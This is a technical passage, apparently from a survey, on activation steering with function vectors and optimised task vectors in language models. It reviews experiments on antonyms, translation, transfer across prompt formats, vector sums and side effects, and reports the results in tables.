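This matrix doubles the vector $(1, 0)$ and then turns it by 90 degrees, giving $(0, 2)$. If the answer words lie along the second axis, the vector points towards them only after the rotation. When Yang and colleagues applied only the fitted rotation to their early vectors, the results pointed much more towards the label words. For late vectors, the rotation changed little, and the later layers mainly changed the vectors' length.

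The overall pattern is more certain than the details of the fitted matrix $W$. A theorem in the paper bounds the error of the new vector, but it assumes more noisy copies than there are numbers in an activation. If the researchers used one copy per review from the vector's training data, they had at most 872 copies for activations of 4,096 numbers, and parts of $W$ would depend on its starting values. Across the 32 layers, accuracy tends to be lower where the predicted error is higher, but the correlation is only −0.49.

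The result is also easier to apply to film reviews than to antonyms. The new vector raises "positive" and "negative" together, without favouring the right one. It works about as well as the trained vector, so a vector for SST-2 seems mainly to make the model answer with one of the labels, while the model's processing of the review determines which. An antonym task has no such short list of answers, and as in the two-word model, a constant shift like $W\theta$ can't by itself choose the right opposite for each query. Yang and colleagues trained antonym vectors but didn't apply this linear analysis to them.

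### Editing a state and steering an answer

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, separate three claims that one might make after a successful change to an activation:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The change affects the output directly | Make the change at the very end of the network and see whether the answer changes |
| The change controls later computation | Make it before later layers and see whether the answer changes |
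| The change sets a state from which the model computes | Write in a different value, vary the next operation, and check that each result follows from the new value |

Their first experiment meets the third standard. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Each state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They edited the activation at this bit's token to represent the opposite value, without changing the text. The model computed the next state from the edited value 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another. With random edits of the same dimension, it did so about 2% of the time.

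They also had to rule out that the edit just carried a particular answer. When they changed the next move, the model's next state changed as the rules required. They then copied in an activation from a run in which the state had led to a conflicting result. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases in one version and 90% in the other. In the rest, it gave the result from the copied run. Mistral-7B gave similar results after the same training.

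A function vector for the first version produced the intended next state 64% of the time, not far below the rate for the direct edit. But the two changes pointed in rather different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.25. Similar success rates are therefore poor evidence that two changes do the same thing inside the model.

Shih and colleagues compared function vectors with the model's own activations on word tasks. They started from ten-shot prompts with shuffled answers and took the model's own activations from matching prompts with correct answers. The scores below measure how much each change favoured the right answer over another one, on a scale where replacing the last token's activation at the chosen layer and all later layers scores 100.

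| Change to the last token's activation | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activations at all remaining layers | 100 | 100 |
| Natural activation at one layer | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Function vector at full strength | 54.4 | 82.4 |
| Function vector scaled to the natural difference | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Another task's function vector, at the same length | 66.5 | −2.8 |
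| Random vector, at the same length | 17.5 | −31.6 |

At full strength, the function vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the correct and shuffled runs at that layer, so they did not recreate the activation that a correct prompt produces there. Only the vector for the right task worked in Llama, but in Qwen a vector for another task worked at least as well. A large disturbance may therefore have helped by weakening the influence of the shuffled examples.

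The choice of layer makes the failure of the natural activation less surprising. The researchers changed the activation at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but the heads whose outputs form the function vectors are all in later layers, so a correct prompt can't have produced those outputs yet. Hendel and colleagues had much more success with a single natural activation, but they picked the best layer and used queries without shuffled examples. Shih and colleagues accept that the model may build a representation of the task at another layer or token. They also tested only one task per model, chosen because the vector worked well on it.

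The researchers also added a function vector and subtracted it some layers later. Its task-specific effect disappeared unless they left the vector in until about layer 22 of 28 in Qwen or layer 18 of 32 in Llama. The model therefore doesn't quickly turn the vector into a representation that lasts without it, which fits the idea that many later heads respond to the vector in the residual stream. In another test, they assigned the answers to arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. The vector's effect didn't swap with them, so the vector isn't a general signal for "the correct answer".

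Under this scheme, the task vectors learned at early layers support the second claim, because later layers must transform them before they favour the answer words. Supporting the third claim would require a task in which the vector stands for a known value and the next operation can vary. A vector that produces the right antonym for many words does combine with the query, but this alone doesn't show what the vector represents.

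### Pathways that only an intervention activates

Unlike a function vector, an optimised vector does not come from activations that the model produces, so it may depend on a hidden pathway. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active and affects behaviour when someone changes an activation.

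Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four models to see whether gradient descent would find them. They trained a direction and then swapped the part of the activation along it between two prompts, for example to make the model continue a sentence about a king with "she". For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81 to 100% of the successful swaps on this pronoun task got most of their effect from the planted pathway. The share was usually much lower on a task about matching verbs to subjects, so gradient descent doesn't always lead to the planted pathway.

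Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful swaps of the same kind in unmodified models showed signs of depending on unusual activity in later units. Their check reliably detects pathways that push individual units outside their normal range, but it misses nearly all pathways that use an unusual combination of normal values. The low rate also may not apply to optimised vectors for antonyms, because a swap takes its new value from a real prompt, while an optimised vector can have any length.

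Liu and Chen discouraged the artificial routes in GPT-2 by adding a training penalty for later activations that differ from natural ones. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied mainly on these routes fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. Nguyen and colleagues' penalties restrict only the vector itself, so their loss does not require later activations to resemble those a prompt would produce.

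## Tests on new formats, tasks and combinations of tasks

An optimised vector that makes the model produce "cold" through an unusual mechanism may work only on prompts that closely resemble its training prompts. Researchers have mostly tested optimised vectors on new words in the same format. Nguyen and colleagues' antonym vector, trained on ten pairs, gave the listed opposite for 51.4% of test words, so it works on words beyond its training pairs. A harder test is to change the text around the word. Other tests apply the vector to a different task, or add the vectors for two tasks and check whether the model performs both at once.

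### The antonym vector in ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues tested their function vectors for GPT-J in five ordinary sentences. At layer 9, they added the vector to the sentence's last token and to every token the model then generated. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared among the first five new tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and x stands for the query word.

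| Sentence | Antonyms, no vector | Antonym vector | English-French vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5 | 55.2 | 51.2 |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3 | 67.7 | 41.7 |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0 | 61.1 | 19.0 |
| A longer sentence about looking x up in a dictionary | 2.7 | 46.0 | 45.6 |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4 | 52.7 | 44.2 |

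The antonym vector scored 48.2% in its original format, so the sentences seem no harder. But the sentence test has more lenient scoring, because the answer can come anywhere in five tokens, not only first. It also uses only words that GPT-J answers correctly with ten examples.

Changing the prompt's layout did more harm. Across twenty other templates and six tasks, the function vectors averaged 40.0% without examples, compared with 57.5% in the template they came from. The spread was 16.7 points, so some layouts must have worked much worse than others.

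### When the answer has a different form

All five sentences are completed with a single word, as the original prompts were. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) also changed the form of the answer in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They extracted function vectors for seven relations between words, including antonyms, from three kinds of few-shot prompt: English word pairs, French or Spanish word pairs, and English multiple-choice questions whose answer is a letter in brackets.

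Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from word pairs and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.1-70B, vectors for different relations had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 if they came from the same type of question. The format therefore affected a vector's direction more than the relation did.

To see how an antonym vector changes the output, the researchers added it to the model on prompts that mixed antonym examples with translations into French. For the query "salty", Llama-3.1-70B without the vector assigned 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose most with the vector added, in percentage points.

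| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French word pairs | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for sweet. So the function vector from French prompts conveyed both the relation and the language, while the one from multiple-choice questions mostly made the model output an opening bracket. The bias towards French was negligible in the smaller models.

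The last column shows Opiełka and colleagues' alternative, concept vectors. Each is the sum of the outputs of attention heads that respond similarly to the same relation in every format, whether or not those heads affect the answer. These vectors are more consistent, but they had hardly any effect on prompts without examples. They seem to strengthen a relation that the prompt already demonstrates, so they can't replace an antonym vector when the prompt is only "hot:".

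Some information can carry over between formats even when the cosine similarity is low. When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from one format into another, the same heads still had the largest effects. It seems that a function vector still works fairly well when the text around the query changes, but that it also carries over the old answer format.

All these results are for extracted vectors. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report testing an optimised vector on a format it wasn't trained on. The closest result is from Gemini 1.5, where a vector trained on multiple-choice questions improved free-form answers in the first version of the model but not the second.

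An optimised vector could well depend more on the format of its training examples than a function vector does. The training loss rewards the reference answer in one exact form, so the vector may suppress a leading space or a quotation mark as well as encode the task. A simple remedy would be to train on the same ten pairs written in several templates, which requires no extra labels.

### A vector for one task, applied to another

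Yang and colleagues applied their SNLI vector to six other tasks. It scored 46.21% on RTE, which also involves judging whether one statement follows from another, 1.30% on capital cities and 0.67% on capitalising the first letter. It scored zero on film reviews, question types and antonyms. They describe the RTE result as nontrivial and conclude that a vector transfers only between tasks that share answer words.

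But RTE has only two answers, "true" and "false", so guessing would score about 50%, or 138 of the 277 questions in its validation set, with a standard error of 8 questions. The vector's score corresponds to 128 correct answers, so there is no sign that it transferred any ability to judge statements. It may have transferred only the tendency to answer with "true" or "false". The two tasks also have nearly identical prompts, which name the possible answers.

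The SNLI vector may have transferred slightly better than its score of about 46% on RTE suggests, because SNLI has a third answer, "maybe", which is always wrong on RTE. Scoring only the "true" and "false" answers would test this. A better control would be a vector trained on SNLI with shuffled labels. If that vector also scored about 46% on RTE, the SNLI vector trained on correct labels would have transferred only the answer words.

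A vector trained on the capital-cities task, which shares no answer words with the other tasks, scored 9.39% on RTE, 5.06% on SNLI and zero on antonyms.

A vector that only makes certain answer words more likely works better for some tasks than others. Todd and colleagues used GPT-J's final matrix to convert their function vectors into word probabilities, then used gradient descent to find new vectors that reproduced the probabilities of the top 100 words. On capital cities, the new vector scored 58.1% and the original 83.2%. On antonyms, the new vector scored 4.8% and the original 48.2%. Once a vector has made city names more likely, the country in the query largely determines which city GPT-J names. Antonyms have no comparably narrow set of answers, so an antonym vector has to convey the relation itself.

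A task vector can work as intended and still score low on other tasks. An antonym vector is meant to produce antonyms, and if it also improved translation, it would probably be encoding something less specific than the antonym task.

### Adding two optimised vectors

Ideally, adding the antonym vector to the English-French vector would make the model answer "hot" with "froid". Nguyen and colleagues tested such sums, using vectors trained separately for the same layer. For comparison, they trained a new vector on ten pairs from each combined task. The table gives the percentage of exact matches. Its last column multiplies the two original vectors' scores on their own tasks, which roughly estimates the model's score if errors in the two steps were independent.

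| Combined task | Sum of two vectors | Retrained vector | Product of separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| French antonyms | 32.4 ± 14.0 | 55.1 ± 7.6 | 40.9 |
| German antonyms | 23.7 ± 4.6 | 54.6 ± 5.3 | 31.9 |
| French synonyms | 64.4 ± 12.5 | 76.8 ± 3.6 | 27.7 |
| German synonyms | 60.1 ± 21.5 | 78.0 ± 4.6 | 21.6 |

The antonym results are good evidence that both vectors contribute. The translation vector alone would turn "hot" into "chaud" and the antonym vector alone would turn it into "cold", so neither could produce many French antonyms, apart from words spelled alike in both languages. Given its large spread, the sum's score of 32.4% is close to what one would expect from doing the two tasks in succession.

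The synonym results are suspiciously high. The sums score more than twice the product. They also score far above the 34.9% that the synonym vector scored on English synonyms, even though finding a synonym and then translating it shouldn't be easier than just finding the synonym.

A likely explanation is that translation alone often gives the right answer. If the data set lists "large" as the synonym of "big", the expected French answer is "grand", which is also the French for "big", so a model that only translates the query is marked correct. The translation vector alone might therefore score about as well as the sum on French synonyms. Nguyen and colleagues do not report this control, which would take one more run, or explain how they made the answers for the combined tasks. Without the control, the 64.4% is poor evidence that the vectors combine.

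Easier words in the combined word lists may also be part of the explanation. The retrained vector scored 78.0% on German synonyms, higher than the German vector's 62.0% on plain translation.

Training the two vectors for the sum took twenty labelled pairs, while the retrained vector took ten and scored higher on all four tasks. Adding vectors therefore makes sense mainly for someone who already has both and has no examples of the combined task. Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare either method with a few-shot prompt for the combined task.

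Yang and colleagues tested a combination that is harder to achieve by translation alone. They added a vector for translating English into French to one for turning masculine nouns into feminine ones, and checked whether the model would answer "actor" with "actrice". Translation alone gives "acteur" and the change of gender alone gives "actress". The summed vector did substantially better than both zero-shot and few-shot prompting, although they show the result only as a chart. Plain translation would still give the right answer for French nouns with a single form for both genders, but it can't explain answers like "actrice".

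### Sums of function vectors

Todd and colleagues combined function vectors for the word-list tasks mentioned earlier. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", for example, the model should name the capital of the last country. They built the vector for this task from three others:

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

The subtraction should remove "take the first word" and "copy it", leaving "take the last word" and "name its capital". The table compares these sums with ten-shot prompting on all available queries, with results in per cent.

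| Task for the last word | GPT-J, prompt | GPT-J, sum | Llama 2 13B, prompt | Llama 2 13B, sum | Llama 2 70B, prompt | Llama 2 70B, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 32 | 60 | 86 | 37 | 81 | 94 |
| First letter, capitalised | 75 | 95 | 85 | 89 | 67 | 68 |
| Antonym | 25 | 7 | 53 | 17 | 67 | 47 |
| French translation | 45 | 6 | 75 | 12 | 84 | 17 |

For capital cities, the sum scored much higher than the prompt in GPT-J, but lower by an even wider margin in Llama 2 13B. The sum scored lower than the prompt on antonyms and French in every model. The addition may not have caused the French scores, because a function vector extracted directly from prompts for the combined task scored only 13 to 32%.

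A sum of task vectors can't encode the order in which to do the tasks, because adding the vectors in either order gives the same result. For example, doubling 3 and then adding one gives 7, whereas adding one and then doubling gives 8. The sum of the vectors for "double" and "add one" can produce at most one of these behaviours. This doesn't matter for the combinations tested so far, because the order either makes no difference or has only one sensible choice.

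### Why one vector might represent only simple mappings

Even without combining vectors, there may be tasks that a single vector can't convey. The conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector acts as one example rests on a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax. Given examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a query $x$, one layer of this transformer can predict, up to a constant factor,

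$$\hat y = \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x) = W x, \qquad W = \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$$

Each example adds a matrix of rank one to $W$, so several examples together can represent a mapping of higher rank. The paper then puts an arrow token between each input and output. It proves that training has critical points (places where the gradient vanishes) at which the first layer writes a weighted sum of the examples into each arrow's activation:

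$$x_\theta = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad y_\theta = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

Moving this activation to a prompt without examples leaves the model with only one example, $(x_\theta, y_\theta)$, so for every query $x$ it predicts $y_\theta\,(x_\theta \cdot x)$, a multiple of $y_\theta$.

Swapping the case of a letter shows the problem. Let "a" be $(1, 0)$ and "A" be $(0, 1)$, and give the model two examples, a → A and A → a. With both in the prompt,

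$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which swaps the two letters. A task vector that weights the examples equally has $x_\theta = y_\theta = (1, 1)$. For the query "a", the prediction is $(1, 1)$, so "a" and "A" get the same score. For "A" the result is the same. Llama-7B made this kind of error in the experiment described earlier, usually naming the right letter but choosing the right case only about half the time.

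No other weights would produce an exact swap. Any rank-one matrix can be written as $W = pq^\top$. If it swaps $x$ and $y$, then $y = (q \cdot x)\,p$ and $x = (q \cdot y)\,p$, so both are multiples of $p$ and $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1, and the two vectors are either equal or exact opposites.

### How far the limit applies to real models

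The swap doesn't have to be exact, because the right word only has to score highest. If the same two examples have weights 1 and −1, then $x_\theta = (1, -1)$ and $y_\theta = (-1, 1)$. The prediction for "a" is $(-1, 1)$, so "A" scores highest, and the prediction for "A" is $(1, -1)$, so "a" scores highest. A rank-one mapping can therefore choose the right case for this pair of letters. A real model might not give the two kinds of example opposite weights, but gradient descent could search for suitable values directly.

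Taken literally, the limit would also rule out capitalising 26 letters, because a rank-one mapping can't do this. Yet the extracted vector did it with 91% accuracy, so the model must be getting the letter from the query and only the choice of case from the vector. Antonyms raise a similar difficulty, since the theorem allows one pair of opposites, but a single rank-one matrix can handle both hot/cold and tall/short only if all four words lie on one line.

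Todd and colleagues' function vector for "the next item" is another difficult case for the theorem. With the vector, GPT-J answered "Sunday" with "Monday", "December" with "January" and "z" with "a"; without it, the model repeated the query. Every day of the week is both an input and an output, and seven different answers can't all be multiples of one vector. GPT-J is nonlinear, so this doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that the theorem doesn't determine what a vector can do in practice.

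When the task mixed two directions, turning present-tense verbs into the past tense and past-tense verbs into the present, the vector scored 33% and the ten-shot prompt 52%. On the equivalent task with singular and plural nouns, they scored 51% and 76%. The prompt had scored 98% and 99% on the two directions of the tense task separately, so mixing them is hard for the model even with a prompt. But mixing usually lowered the vector's score considerably more than the prompt's.

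The vector is conjectured to act as one example, so the table also compares a vector extracted from ten examples with a prompt containing one ordinary example. The figures are average accuracy in LLaMA 13B, in per cent.

| Group of tasks | Vector, no examples | One example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 68.8 | 69.5 |
| Algorithmic | 86.2 | 73.7 |
| Translation | 73.5 | 57.8 |
| Grammar | 85.2 | 56.2 |
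| Mixed directions | 50.7 | 44.8 |

The vector did clearly better in four of the five groups, so a task vector is evidently not interchangeable with an ordinary example. This doesn't refute the conjecture, since a weighted sum of ten examples may be more informative than any one of them.

To test whether several vectors work better than one, the researchers put a separate task vector at every arrow of a prompt with four examples. Accuracy on the mixed tasks was 72.5%, compared with 70.4% for a vector at the last arrow only and 67.2% for the prompt alone. But each vector came from its own ten-shot prompt, so the improvement also required many more example slots.

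All the task vectors in these experiments were extracted, not trained. Training would not remove the limitation in the simplified transformer, because any single pair $(x_\theta, y_\theta)$ gives a rank-one mapping. It might do so in a real model, as in the earlier toy model of "hot" and "cold". Training a vector on both uppercase and lowercase letters would be an easy test, but neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report one.

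### Uneven effects across inputs

Average scores can hide large differences between tasks and between words. Todd and colleagues' function vectors had little effect on GPT-J's performance at giving synonyms, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, naming an athlete's sport or putting a word's first letter into lower case.

Exact-match scoring counts some near misses as failures. GPT-J translated "wolf" wrongly even with the English-French vector, but the vector had raised the log-probability of "lou", the beginning of the correct "loup", by 6.3, which multiplies its probability by more than 500. It raised the log-probability of "ours", the French for "bear", by almost as much. The vector thus moved the model towards French animal names without clearly favouring the correct one.

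The evidence for optimised word vectors consists mainly of differences between training runs. The summed vectors' score on German synonyms had a spread of 21.5 points, and the results of one-example vectors on other tasks depended heavily on the example. Nguyen and colleagues do not report which words their vectors get wrong. It would be useful to know whether these are rare words, which the model may not know well anyway, or common words unlike the ten in training.

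### Side effects on other text

The sentence tests also show that a function vector can make a model produce antonyms where they are not wanted. With the vector, GPT-J wrote that "limitless" means "finite", that "marriage" means "divorce" and that "erroneous" is a synonym for "correct". These outputs count as successes in a test of portability, but the resulting sentences are false.

The English-French vector sometimes made GPT-J translate more than the word. After giving "lien" as a synonym for "link", GPT-J continued the whole sentence in French. This may be partly because Todd and colleagues also added the vector at every generated token. Adding it only once, as Nguyen and colleagues do, would probably reduce the problem, although a model that has started writing in French tends to continue in it.

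Optimised concept vectors lowered a chat model's arithmetic score in the tests described earlier, but there is no equivalent measurement for optimised antonym or translation vectors. Yang and colleagues' transfer scores don't provide one, because the queries had no examples and the model would have done badly on many of them even without a vector.

A more useful test would add the antonym vector to a prompt with eight solved film-review examples and measure how far accuracy falls. The drop could be large, because when Hendel and colleagues' extracted vectors conflicted with the examples in the prompt, the model usually followed the vectors. A user who knows which queries call for an antonym can avoid the drop by adding the vector only to those queries. A system that handles mixed requests would need a way to decide when to add it.
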